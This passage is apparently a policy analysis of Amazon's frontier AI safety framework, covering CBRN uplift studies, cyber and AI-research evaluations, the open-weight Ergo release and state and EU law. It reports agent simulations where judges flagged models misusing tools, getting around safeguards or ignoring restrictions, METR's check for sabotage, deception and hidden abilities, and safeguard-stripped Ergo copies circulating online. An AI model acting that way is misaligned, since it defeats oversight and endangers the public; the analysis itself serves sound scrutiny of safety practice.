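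Amazon and Nemesys published a much more detailed account six months later. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of an unnamed "pre-release frontier model". This may well be the Lite study, since several of the same people wrote both papers and the radiological finding matches. But Gupta and colleagues count 527 participants and describe somewhat different repairs, so the model could also be Nova 2 Pro, which Nemesys assessed too.

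The participants had typically taken at least one relevant university course but had not completed a degree in the subject. They wrote plans for imaginary attacks. One group used the model and another used an ordinary search engine. A third group wrote a plan with the search engine on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. This let the researchers measure how much the model helped people create a plan and how much it helped them improve one. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

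The framework doesn't specify whether "publicly available" tools include other companies' AI models. In this study, Amazon did not count them and used a search engine as the comparison, so its model had to appear safe against the weaker alternative.

Gupta and colleagues also supply the numbers that the framework lacks. They count a model as over the line if it meets four criteria at once:

- **Material uplift.** On at least one measure of quality, the model improves both new and revised plans by at least 10% of the scale, and the improvement is statistically significant.
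- **Expert-level instruction.** Experts rate at least 10% of the sampled help as equal to an expert's.
- **Practical guidance.** More than 70% of the plans written with the model draw on at least one scientific or technical instruction from it.
- **Reliability.** The experts' estimates of the plan's chance of success exceed a level based on how often real attempts have succeeded.

The model scored 96% to 98% on the criterion for practical guidance in every domain. The test searched for words such as "steps" and "gram", so nearly any technical conversation would pass. The other results varied more.

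| Domain | Material uplift | Help rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Estimated chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (below the level) | 11% (above) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (below) | 2.6% (below) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (above) | 21% (above) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (below) | Not assessed |

The model met every criterion for exceeding the thresholds in the radiological domain. Amazon then trained it on targeted examples and updated the content filters. When retested, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is roughly how the framework is supposed to work, and Amazon deserves credit for publishing an unwelcome result.

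If the model was Lite, however, the claim that it stayed below the "overall" threshold needs justification. The framework's test is whether a non-expert could reliably produce and deploy "a CBRN weapon", which includes a radiological weapon. A model does not have to help with all four kinds to cross the threshold. Nemesys may have used different criteria to judge Lite, but Krishna and colleagues do not explain what "overall" means. Crossing the threshold should also trigger a report to senior executives. Neither paper mentions such a report, although Gupta and colleagues write that the findings informed deployment decisions.

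The order of events is also unclear. On 2 December 2025, the day Lite went on general sale, Amazon wrote that its weapons assessments were continuing and that Nova 2 was below the threshold in "current evaluations". Krishna and colleagues do not say when Amazon added the extra filters, so customers may have had Lite before Amazon got the final results or added the filters.

The rule for material uplift is rather lenient. If experts put a plan's chance of success at 5% without the model and 14% with it, the chance would have nearly tripled, but the increase of nine percentage points would not count. The groups were also small, with 35 to 49 people each, so a moderate effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The finding of no material uplift in biology is therefore much stronger evidence against large effects than against moderate ones.

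### Offensive cyber operations

Both models showed considerable knowledge of computer security. Lite scored above 85% on two of the knowledge benchmarks, CyberMetric and SECURE-CWET, about level with or slightly above Amazon's earlier models. Neither model was good at applying this knowledge. Cybench consists of 40 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver has to defeat a program's security to find hidden text. Premier solved one alone and three with guidance, the same numbers as Nova Pro. Lite solved four alone and six with guidance.

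Krishna and colleagues describe Lite's improvement as a "7.5% performance uplift", but the increase was 7.5 percentage points. Their wording makes the change sound smaller than it was, since Lite, working alone, solved four times as many puzzles as Premier had. The numbers are too small to establish a trend, and most of the gains were on easy puzzles.

Amazon gave a very different figure to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which scores developers on their openness. In Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, Amazon says Premier scored about 0.80 on capture-the-flag puzzles. The chart in Krishna and colleagues' report on Premier only goes up to 0.20, so Amazon probably meant 0.08.

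Krishna and colleagues often explained Premier's failures as a result of safety training. In one puzzle, content filters stopped Premier before it produced a working attack. In several others, it described a sound plan but did not finish, which they attributed to "alignment-driven behavior rather than a gap in technical knowledge". They present this as good news, but if they are right, the low score reflects Premier's safety training as well as its ability, and someone who bypassed that training would have a more capable hacking tool than the score suggests. It is just as likely that Premier couldn't finish the puzzles.

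Amazon's own security staff did the human testing. They tried to get Premier to help write malicious software that security products would miss, and to find flaws in old versions of open-source programs, released before developers fixed those flaws. Finding such flaws is close to the ability that the cyber threshold covers. Krishna and colleagues do not report how many Premier found, only that its guardrails were "capable" and that the model met the safety requirements.

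Amazon tested Lite on practice networks from Hack The Box, a company that trains security professionals. The networks imitate those of real organisations, and Amazon chose private exercises so that the model could not have seen the solutions in training. Lite worked alone at first, then with extra information where it had failed, and finally alongside a person. The testers saw a "marginal improvement" in cloud security, within 10% of what people achieved without the model. Krishna and colleagues don't give the number of testers or explain how they set the human baseline.

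This test was more realistic than puzzles, and nothing in it suggests that Lite could have given a moderately skilled attacker new, high-value vulnerabilities. But readers have to rely on Amazon's own account, because neither report names an outside assessor for cyber risk. *Amazon Nova 2 Lite*, AWS's guide for customers, mentions work with specialised firms and academics on cybersecurity but does not name them or give their findings.

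### Automated AI research

Amazon tested both models on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning tasks in which an AI agent writes and runs code with limited computing power. Krishna and colleagues describe the same three tasks in each report.

Lite reasoned better than Premier but was not clearly better at research. One task was to repair a language model with a damaged component, and both models failed. Premier worked out the damaged model's correct dimensions but submitted something that did not run, while Lite gave up when the dimensions did not match. Another task was to speed up a training program without changing its results. Premier found some plausible improvements, and Lite reached a valid solution by trial and error. The last task was to build a working language model from a restricted set of operations. Premier's version ran but was no better than the starting point, and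 Lite had nothing valid to submit because it did not train its version.

METR, the nonprofit that had commented on Amazon's draft framework, reviewed this evidence. For Premier, METR read the full records of six tasks, rescored the submissions, and found that every submission either did not work or was much worse than the reference solution. It also judged that better prompting or modest retraining would probably not change the conclusion.

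METR wrote that it believed "overall" that Lite did not cross the threshold, based mainly on records and scores that Amazon had supplied. Amazon also gave METR information to rule out severe "under-elicitation", which is a failure to draw out a model's full ability, and to establish the maximum time the company had used Lite internally before releasing it. That maximum matters because the framework does not delay internal use.

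This is the best supported of Amazon's conclusions, because a model that cannot complete a few short engineering tasks is far from being able to replace human researchers. Even a fairly large testing error would not change the conclusion.

Amazon also put groups of AI agents through 100 simulated research projects, with a separate agent inventing scenarios meant to elicit bad behaviour. Other models judged whether the agents had misused tools, got around safeguards or ignored restrictions. The judges flagged 32.2% of the Premier agents, compared with 17.4% of the Nova Pro agents. They flagged something in 56% of the Premier scenarios and 33% of the Nova Pro ones.

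Krishna and colleagues suggest that a more capable model has more complex interactions and therefore more chances to be flagged. They add that none of the behaviour crossed a threshold, but Amazon has no threshold for misbehaviour by the AI itself. METR reviewed the records and saw no early signs of sabotage or strategic deception. But it noted that safety filters had been active and recommended repeating some of the tests without them to check that the model was not hiding its abilities.

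Amazon wrote at the launch of Nova 2 that it had run simulation tests on the new models, but the report on Lite does not include the results. Lite's figure would have been interesting because the rate of flagged behaviour had nearly doubled from one model to the next.

### From scores to "safe for public release"

Neither evaluation gives a score at which a model would have crossed a threshold. Krishna and colleagues write that the definition of each threshold is "based on results from evaluations", and that Amazon sends prompts and answers to outside assessors for a final judgment. The verdict of "safe" was therefore an expert opinion informed by the scores. That is a reasonable way to decide a hard question, but it means no published result would have required Amazon to reach a different verdict. Gupta and colleagues' criteria are an improvement because outsiders can check future models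 against them. But they cover only CBRN weapons, and the researchers expect to adjust the values as models improve.

The benchmarks do not match the thresholds well. The CBRN benchmarks cover biology and chemistry but have no separate test of radiological or nuclear weapons, and the expert review of Premier covered only biology. When Nemesys later tested Lite on all four kinds of weapon, it found the uplift in the radiological domain, which the benchmarks do not test separately. Premier may have had a similar problem that nobody noticed. The cyber threshold concerns new flaws in important software, while puzzles with known solutions measure a more basic skill. A model that fails the puzzles is probably below the threshold, but one that solves them could be above or below it.

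Both evaluations also fail to separate what a model can do from what its safeguards let it do, a distinction the framework makes. Filters were active during at least some of Premier's tests. For Lite, Krishna and colleagues write that the chemical, biological and nuclear weapons results confirmed "the effectiveness of our existing safety systems", so those systems were presumably on. Neither report describes testing a version of the model trained not to refuse, which is a common way to measure full ability. Stanford CRFM gave Amazon no credit for showing the effect of its safeguards, because Amazon had not published results with and without them.

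A test with safeguards on is informative for customers who use a model only through Amazon's own service, since they will face the same safeguards. Even for them there are gaps, because AWS says that Lite supports more than 200 languages but that its guardrails are intended for only 15 of them. Such a test is also a poor guide to what a thief could do with the model's weights, or what a customer could do after retraining the model.

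The testers made some effort to bring out the models' abilities. They ran Lite at three levels of reasoning effort and reported the best result for most benchmarks, and they guided both models through the hacking puzzles. Amazon told Stanford that selected customers also used Premier in a private beta for four to five weeks, before Amazon had finished its evaluations. The beta probably helped to find faults, but it also gave outsiders access to the model before the release decision.

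Amazon claims more support from its outside evaluators than they gave. In both reports, Krishna and colleagues write that "external reviewers concur" that the model is safe for public release. METR's published statement on Lite concerns only automated research, and Nemesys assessed only CBRN weapons. Since Amazon named no outside reviewer for cyber risk, nobody outside the company has publicly endorsed the whole conclusion.

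The evaluators' independence is also hard to judge. Amazon told Stanford that it contracts and pays its evaluators and listed METR among them, but it did not disclose terms such as who controls publication. METR describes its work with Amazon as a partnership to pilot risk assessments and says that the company provided access and tokens. Nemesys staff co-wrote Gupta and colleagues' paper, so they helped write the criteria as well as run the study. None of this discredits the evaluators' findings, and Nemesys in particular reported results unfavourable to Amazon. But the term "independent auditors", which both of Amazon's reports use, is too strong.

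The security company Alice also tested Premier. Alice's *Validate Model Safety and Benchmark Against Competitors for Responsible Deployment* (2026) rates it safer than competing models. The tests covered Amazon's eight general categories of responsible AI, such as fairness and privacy, and have little bearing on whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

On the published evidence, Amazon was very probably right that neither model could automate AI research, and probably right about hacking. Its case on weapons was weaker, because it had no measurement of uplift for Premier, and that model answered most of the questions it should have refused. Amazon had a much better study of Lite, but it found a problem.

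### Nova models without a published evaluation

Lite was the cheaper of the two main text models in the Nova 2 family, and Nova 2 Pro was the stronger, particularly at programming. Pro solved 61.5% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified and 41.3% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench, compared with 53.6% and 32.5% for Lite. Amazon's results for Lite therefore cannot show that Pro was below the thresholds, especially the one for cyber operations.

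| Model | What Amazon has published about its safety under the framework |
|---|---|
| Nova Premier | Conclusions at launch, then a full report |
| Nova 2 Lite | Conclusions at launch, then a full report |
| Nova 2 Pro | Conclusions without scores; outside assessors took part |
| Nova 2 Omni | Conclusions without scores |
| Nova 2 Sonic | Not among the Nova 2 models that Amazon lists as tested |
| Nova Act | A statement that Lite's results also apply to it |

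Amazon wrote in its technical report on Nova 2 that it had tested Lite, Pro and Omni in all three risk areas and found them below the thresholds. Nemesys and METR helped assess both Lite and Pro, but there seems to be no full report on Pro or Omni. The unnamed model in Gupta and colleagues' paper may be Pro, in which case Amazon has published part of the evidence without naming the model. Sonic, a speech-to-speech model, is less obviously a "frontier model".

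Amazon had promised safety reports on other Nova models "as they are made generally available". Pro may never have reached that stage, since LLM Reference's *Amazon Nova 2 Pro*, a page in an online model directory, still described it as a preview in June 2026. Amazon can therefore say it kept its promise. But it gave Nova Forge customers early access to both Pro and Omni in December 2025, so outsiders were using the most capable Nova model while the public had only a few paragraphs about its dangers.

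Nova Act, Amazon's browser agent, runs on a custom version of Lite. It went on general sale the same day as Lite, according to AWS's *Build agents to automate production UI workflows with Amazon Nova Act (GA)* (2025). Krishna and colleagues call their results for Lite "indicative" of the model behind Act and give no separate scores for it. This assumption is fair for knowledge of weapons, because training a model to use a browser is unlikely to teach it much about pathogens. It is weaker for cyber operations, because Lite's main weakness in the hacking tests was turning knowledge into successful action, and Amazon customised Act's model to act reliably on live websites.

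## Can the framework govern Ergo, a model anyone can download?

The framework can stop Amazon from releasing a dangerous open-weight model, but it gives Amazon very little control over one after release. Customers use the Nova models through Amazon's servers, where the company can add filters, watch for abuse and withdraw a model that proves dangerous. Ergo's users can run it on their own machines, where Amazon can do none of this.

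### What Amazon released

Amazon built Ergo for programming and for agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion for each token, because its mixture-of-experts design sends each token through a few specialised parts of the network. This makes it much cheaper to run than its size suggests. According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German guide to the model and its licence, Ergo can take in a million tokens at once but reads only text.

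The table gives more of Amazon's launch results, including those for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight competitor. "Best closed model" means the highest score among Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best closed model | GPT-5.5 (previous generation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Quality (Amazon's own test) | 32.1 | 28.1 | 51.6 | 22.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 13.1 |
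| ProgramBench | 23.5 | 24.1 | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| FrontierML | 24.5 | 29.6 | 57.5 | 6.4 |

Ergo trails furthest on ProgramBench, where it got about a third of Opus 5.5's score. On the independent Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, Ergo scored 38 and Kimi scored 47. DeSantis understated the gap when he called Ergo "not quite as good as the latest generation closed weight models" (quoted by Gupta in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*).

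Ergo's weights are on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Amazon's licence lets people use Ergo commercially, retrain it, pass it on and sell it. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) describes the main commercial restriction, under which a company that offers Ergo to others as a model service needs a separate agreement with Amazon if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any twelve months. An acceptable use policy forbids committing fraud, attacking other people's systems and deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards.

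### What Amazon has published about dangerous abilities

In the framework, Amazon promises to publish information about its safety evaluations in connection with the launch of a frontier model. Amazon introduced Ergo as a "frontier open-weights model", so it would have trouble arguing that the promise does not apply. However, the phrase could mean only that Ergo is at the frontier of open-weight models.

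None of the twelve benchmarks in Amazon's launch table measures whether the model can help with CBRN weapons or hacking. FrontierML, a machine-learning test, is somewhat relevant to automated research, but Amazon does not relate the score to its threshold for that capability. Web and news searches in early December 2026 found no evaluation of Ergo under the framework like those Krishna and colleagues wrote for Premier and Lite. KIberblick and The Rundown AI cover the licence and the coding results in some detail but mention no tests for dangerous abilities.

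Amazon may still have run such tests. The framework lets Amazon report them in a few sentences of a model card, and a longer report could follow, as one did for Premier. For now, outsiders seem to have no detailed results to check.

A delay matters more for Ergo than it did for Nova. If a late report reveals a problem with a hosted model, Amazon can strengthen the filters for every customer at once, but it can't do that for copies of Ergo on other people's computers. Amazon had itself called for "rigorous testing" and safeguards in September, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026).

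### Which safeguards survive a download

Amazon's filters for prompts and answers run separately from the model. Amazon can keep using them on Bedrock, but someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out. A company that builds a product on Ergo can add its own filters to limit what customers do with the product, but these have no effect on anyone else's copy.

Encryption, isolated networks and hardware tokens protected Ergo's weights until 1 December. Their main purpose was to prevent theft, but now anyone can download the weights. These measures still help protect the official copy from tampering.

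Removing hazardous material from the training data is probably the most durable safeguard. If a model never learned how to make a pathogen, a user can't recover that knowledge by switching off a filter. They would have to find the missing material and train the model on it. This works less well for hacking, because a model needs to understand how software fails in order to repair it.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its weights, so the refusals come with every copy. But a user who has the weights can change them again. KIberblick reported on 2 December, the day after the release, that versions of Ergo with the safeguards bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face. Amazon's refusals therefore seem to have held back determined users for about a day, although KIberblick did not test how well these versions worked or what they would answer.

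Amazon also promises in the framework that its models will be "resilient to malicious customer fine-tuning efforts". Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data, and protection against its misuse matters most for an open-weight model. Amazon does not explain how it makes a model resilient or how much retraining the protection should withstand. When customers fine-tune a model on Amazon's servers, the company can check their data and stop the job, but someone with a downloaded copy can try different methods in private until one works.

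Amazon can follow its incident response procedures only after it learns of an incident. It has no record of what people ask a private copy of Ergo, so it will usually learn of misuse from the victims, the police or the press. It can then fix the version on Bedrock, publish a safer version for download and ask Hugging Face to take down modified copies, but people who already have the old weights can keep using them.

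The licence gives Amazon a legal basis for such requests, and a business with a reputation to protect will probably obey it. An acceptable use policy is unlikely to deter a criminal who plans to break into a hospital's network. The revenue limit will be easier to enforce, because large hosting companies are easy to find and sue, but it protects Amazon's cloud business rather than the public.

Ergo's size is an obstacle too, though Amazon did not design it as a safeguard. The smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes, and according to Gupta, the smallest setup in the guides for running it is a server with eight high-end Nvidia chips, which costs $400,000 to $500,000. This rules out home computers. But people can rent such a server by the hour, and in one test that Gupta cites, running Ergo privately cost only about twice as much as using Bedrock. Hosting companies below the revenue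 limit can also offer Ergo without a separate agreement, so a user may not need to buy or rent a server.

### Why everything depends on the test before release

Releasing Ergo openly is consistent with the framework if Amazon tested the model and found it below all three thresholds. The framework's rules never mention open weights, and they require special safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold. The framework also says that models "may not be publicly released unless safeguards are applied". Taken alone, that sentence would cover every frontier model, but in context it probably refers to models that have crossed a threshold. Even if it does cover Ergo, Amazon could argue that the model's refusal training satisfies it.

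The framework comes close to banning open release of a model above a threshold, although Amazon does not put it that way. Amazon's leaders would have to be satisfied that malicious people could not reliably access the dangerous ability. Amazon could release the imaginary Model X as a hosted model because filters and refusals made a working attack hard to get. If Amazon published the weights, a hacker could remove both and have something close to the unprotected model.

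The release decision therefore has to depend entirely on the maximal capability evaluation. If testers underestimate a hosted model, its filters may still stop some of the misuse, and Amazon can withdraw the model when it discovers the mistake. With an open-weight model, Amazon has to get the evaluation right before release, because it cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

The test should therefore measure what a capable and malicious user could make the model do. Testers would need to train a copy not to refuse, fine-tune it on hazardous material and give it good tools. They should also leave a margin for error, because people will keep finding better ways to use the same weights for years. Amazon's published tests of Nova fell well short of this, since neither report describes a version trained not to refuse. That weakness was tolerable when customers could use the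 models only through Amazon, but it would be serious in a test of Ergo.

The unnamed model that exceeded Amazon's radiological criteria passed only after more training and new filters. If Ergo had produced the same result, the filters would have been useless on downloaded copies, and users could have tried to reverse the training. Amazon has not disclosed whether Ergo went through a similar study. Ergo's specialisation in code is little reassurance, since a model of its size can hold much knowledge about other subjects.

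Automated research is a smaller worry, because Ergo is very unlikely to be able to replace the researchers who built it. It scored less than half of what Opus 5.5 did on FrontierML, and Amazon's engineers still use Claude for some of their work. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes an interview in which Ron Diamant, a vice president in Amazon's chip business, said the engineers turn to Ergo when time and cost per task matter most.

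### What Ergo's coding scores imply about hacking

Of the framework's thresholds, Ergo seems most likely to approach the one for offensive cyber operations. To find a new flaw, an agent has to read unfamiliar code, guess where it might fail, write a program to test the guess and try again, much as software engineers do when they look for bugs. Nova 2 Lite had extensive knowledge of computer security but usually failed to turn it into a working attack. Amazon designed Ergo to be good at carrying out technical work, and Ergo beat GPT-5.5 on every coding benchmark Amazon reported, usually by a wide margin. If GPT-5.5 was useful to hackers, Ergo may well be too.

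Ergo's low score on very long tasks is only partly reassuring. An attacker who wants to move through a company's network unnoticed for days needs an agent that can stick to a plan, and Ergo failed most of Amazon's longest tasks. But the threshold concerns finding flaws and automating their exploitation, and an attacker can often divide that work into shorter tasks.

Most of these scores also count only a model's first attempt at each task. An attacker can make many attempts and check automatically whether any worked. Amazon reports that Ergo took an average of 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task on its main software engineering test. If looking for a flaw cost the same and each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, a hundred attempts would cost $141 and have about a 95% chance of finding at least one usable flaw. The 3% is invented, and the true figure could be close to zero for well-protected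 software. But a cheap, fast model can be more useful to an attacker than one would expect from its benchmark scores.

Coding scores cannot show whether Ergo has crossed the threshold. Amazon may have removed material on exploits from the training data, and a model that fixes known bugs may be poor at finding subtle flaws that experts have missed. The scores also don't measure uplift for a moderately skilled person. Amazon could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing Ergo's results on Cybench and the practice networks it used to test Lite. An uplift study with Ergo's refusals removed would be even better.

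The result would also depend on whether Amazon counts Kimi, which anyone can already download, as a "publicly available" tool. If it does, Ergo probably provides little uplift. If Amazon compares Ergo with a search engine, as it did in its weapons study, the uplift could be large. Amazon should disclose which comparison it chose, because the choice could determine whether Ergo was judged safe to release.

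### The case for and against open release

Amazon argues for open weights mainly because they give customers control over their AI. Some companies don't want to send confidential code or documents to anyone else's computers, and others want to train a model on their own data. Gupta reports that Matt Wood, AWS's chief AI and technology officer, argued that no American company offered a competitive open-weight model and that one should. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that AWS's customers had also asked for such a model. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, invited people to "fine-tune it, modify it, and build it into your commercial products", Herrera reports.

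There is demand for open-weight models. Gupta cites a survey by research firm Futurum in which 42% of businesses already ran them in production, mostly for routine or sensitive work. European customers have a particular reason to want the weights. AWS doesn't store Ergo users' data on Bedrock or train on it, but KIberblick found that requests from AWS's European regions may go to data centres anywhere in the world. A German hospital that has to keep patient records in Europe would need to run Ergo itself or find a European host.

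Open weights also help safety researchers, who can study the model's internals, repeat Amazon's tests and look for faults without asking permission. If Amazon had kept Ergo closed, people who wanted to use a powerful model without a company monitoring them could still have downloaded Kimi.

This last point is the best safety argument for releasing Ergo, but it gets weaker if every developer uses it, because the capabilities of freely available models can then keep rising without anyone deciding that the total risk is acceptable. Ergo is also better than Kimi in some ways that matter to an attacker. On Amazon's main software engineering test, it solved more tasks, finished them in about two-thirds of the time and cost about 10% less per task.

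The main argument against release is that it can't be undone. If a company discovers too late that its model can find serious flaws in hospital software, it can withdraw a hosted model and lose money, but if the model is open it can only warn the hospitals. Amazon also gains commercially from openness, since many users will find it easier to pay for Ergo on Bedrock than to run it themselves. That is a legitimate reason to publish a model, but it gives Amazon an incentive to interpret a borderline test result favourably.

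Ergo probably adds only modestly to the danger from models that people could already download. This judgment is based on comparing Ergo's general ability with Kimi's, which is weak evidence. The same argument would not apply to a successor that led the field, as DeSantis hopes a future Amazon model will, and the framework would not require a stricter test before Amazon published that model's weights.

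### Nova Forge as a middle course

Amazon was already letting customers change its models without giving them the weights. Nova Forge lets a company start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained Nova model, and continue the training with its own data on Amazon's servers. This can change a model more thoroughly than fine-tuning a finished one.

A customer using Forge could add hazardous material while the model is still learning basic skills, and Amazon's evaluation of the standard model might then reveal little about the customer's version. AWS acknowledges a similar limit for Nova 2 Lite, saying that not everything in the model's service card applies to versions that customers adapt through SageMaker AI, AWS's service for training models.

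But Amazon knows who its Forge customers are, and it controls the computers they train on. It could screen their data, test the finished model, refuse to host one that failed, and close the account of a customer who built something dangerous. A bank could train a coding model on its own software this way without the weights being public, although it could not run the model on its own computers.

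## What can make Amazon keep to its framework, and has it done so?

On the public record, Amazon has kept some of its promises for the Nova models and may have broken one over Ergo. Outsiders can't judge whether it has kept several others. The framework has no legal force, but laws in California, New York and the European Union could penalise some breaches. Whether those laws apply depends partly on how much computing power Amazon used to train its models, which it does not publish.

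### Four promises and the public record

| Promise | What the public record shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Test each frontier model before deployment | Premier: conclusions at launch. Nova 2 Lite: weapons testing still under way on launch day. Ergo: no published tests found | Kept for Premier's public release; impossible to tell for Lite and Ergo |
| Publish safety information in connection with a launch | Premier and Lite: conclusions at launch, scores weeks later. Ergo: nothing found in the first days | Kept for Premier and Lite; apparently not yet kept for Ergo |
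| Retest a deployed model before any major update | No sign of a major update to a text model already on sale | Impossible to tell |
| Revisit the framework at least once a year | No revised version or notice of a review found | Impossible to tell |

Whether Amazon kept its promise with Premier depends on whether giving selected customers a private beta counts as deployment, because Amazon told Stanford CRFM that it evaluated the model between the beta and the general release. Amazon also said that beta customers may not pass the model on to their own users, and most people would not call such a trial a launch. Lite is a harder case because Amazon was still assessing the weapons risk on the day it put the model on general sale. It had some results by then, and the framework doesn't specify how complete the testing must be.

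Amazon can keep the second promise with a few sentences in a model card, though for Premier and Lite it eventually published much more. Ergo came out on 1 December 2026, so Amazon still has time to publish something that fairly counts as connected with the launch. If it doesn't, the failure to publish will be its clearest breach so far.

xAI has already broken a similar promise. Stelling and colleagues found that the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. California's law on AI safety frameworks was not yet in force then.

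Outsiders would struggle to spot a breach of the promise to retest, because Amazon lists changes to its models in a user guide but does not disclose how it decides what counts as a new version. When Amazon reported to Stanford CRFM in 2025, the video generator Nova Reel was the only Nova model with a new version. Amazon tested Nova 2 as a new family, which avoided the question of whether its models were new versions of earlier ones. The promise now matters more for Lite and Ergo, which Amazon still supports, than for the older models. Several of those were approaching end-of-life deadlines on Bedrock by July 2026, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026).

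### No revised framework since February 2025

The first annual review was due by February 2026. Web searches in early December 2026 found only the original framework, and Amazon's report to the OECD in autumn 2025 still linked to it. But Amazon promised only to "revisit" the text each year and update it "as necessary", so it could have reviewed the framework, decided that nothing needed changing and not announced the review. Amazon could confirm that a review took place by adding a dated note to the document.

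Amazon also promises to update the framework "in connection with significant technological developments", and there have been several. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run. Amazon's cyber threshold concerns this kind of work. Amazon has also started releasing open-weight models, which the framework doesn't mention. A careful review would probably have found something to change.

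Other companies have revised their frameworks, and some of the changes made them weaker. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if they approached their own red lines. Some made the pledge depend on what competitors do. Amazon never promised to stop training a dangerous model, so it had no such pledge to weaken. Its promise to hold back a release has not changed.

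### Amazon's account to the OECD

Amazon described its internal oversight in a report for the G7's Hiroshima process, a voluntary scheme in which companies answer standard questions and the OECD publishes their answers. Amazon wrote that a central Responsible AI Governance team works with similar teams across the company and assesses whether the people building models are meeting its requirements. It also said that it keeps internal records of how it handles reported incidents and monitors its models for misuse after release.

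This is evidence that Amazon has done at least some of the internal work the framework calls for. The framework requires Amazon to make it part of a company-wide governance programme, and the report describes such a programme in general terms. But the report gives little detail where an outsider would most want it. Asked when and under what circumstances it updates its policies, Amazon replied that it does so as technology, risks and best practices change, and did not mention the annual review. Asked whether it reports incidents publicly, it wrote that it shares insights with "relevant stakeholders" and, as with many other questions, referred readers to the framework.

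Amazon has done more than it promised in some respects. It wrote full reports on Premier and Lite and named its outside testers, though it had committed to neither. Its OECD report was also voluntary. But Amazon can stop this voluntary work whenever it becomes inconvenient.

### What the law adds

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026, with some provisions from 2027 | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
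| Does it cover Amazon? | Only if Amazon's training reaches the computing threshold | Probably on the same condition | Yes; the strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk" |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

#### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. He had vetoed a stronger bill the year before, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) described the new one as "very light-touch". The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets each company write its own. A developer can face a civil penalty for failing to comply with its framework, making a false statement or not publishing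 a required document.

SB 53 could therefore turn some of Amazon's voluntary promises into legal duties. A covered company must review its framework at least once a year, and the framework must address models the company uses internally. Amazon's February 2025 framework would need more on internal use, because it ties its main decision to public release.

A developer must also publish a report whenever it deploys a new or substantially changed frontier model. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and describe what part outsiders played. If SB 53 covers Ergo, Amazon would have to publish more than the few sentences that would satisfy its own promise.

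It is unclear whether SB 53 covers Amazon. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Amazon told Stanford CRFM that it does not disclose how much computing it uses for training. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the strictest rules apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amazon takes in more than that every day.

A rough calculation suggests that Ergo could fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, and Ergo uses 55 billion parameters per token, so Amazon would have needed about 300 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. The largest training sets that developers had disclosed by 2025 contained tens of trillions. Later stages of training, such as trial-and-error practice on tasks, would add more operations, perhaps a lot more.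 The next frontier model from Pieter Abbeel's group could well cross the threshold even if Ergo did not.

Web searches found no framework or transparency report that Amazon labelled as complying with SB 53. Anthropic, by contrast, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before the law took effect. Amazon may believe that none of its models is large enough for the law to cover, or it may regard its existing framework as sufficient. The public evidence doesn't support concluding that Amazon failed to comply, though that remains possible.

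The penalty is too small to matter much by itself. Amazon plans to spend about $1 million on capital projects every two and a half minutes in 2026. A lawsuit by the state would be more damaging, because it could embarrass the company and make internal documents public. However, Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as violating a framework. The law may reward vague promises, because prosecutors can check a company's conduct against a numerical threshold more easily than against Amazon's undefined "material uplift."

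Employees may be better placed than the state to expose a breach, because many of Amazon's promises concern events that outsiders never see, such as a report to senior leaders about a dangerous test result. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains that whistleblowers can sue an employer that retaliates against them or unlawfully restricts their reporting, and that once they make an initial case, the employer must disprove the claim. Members of the public cannot sue over the rest of the law.

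Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office will publish an annual summary from 2027, but by law it must combine the reports and remove names, so an incident at Amazon could appear there without the public knowing it was Amazon's.

#### New York

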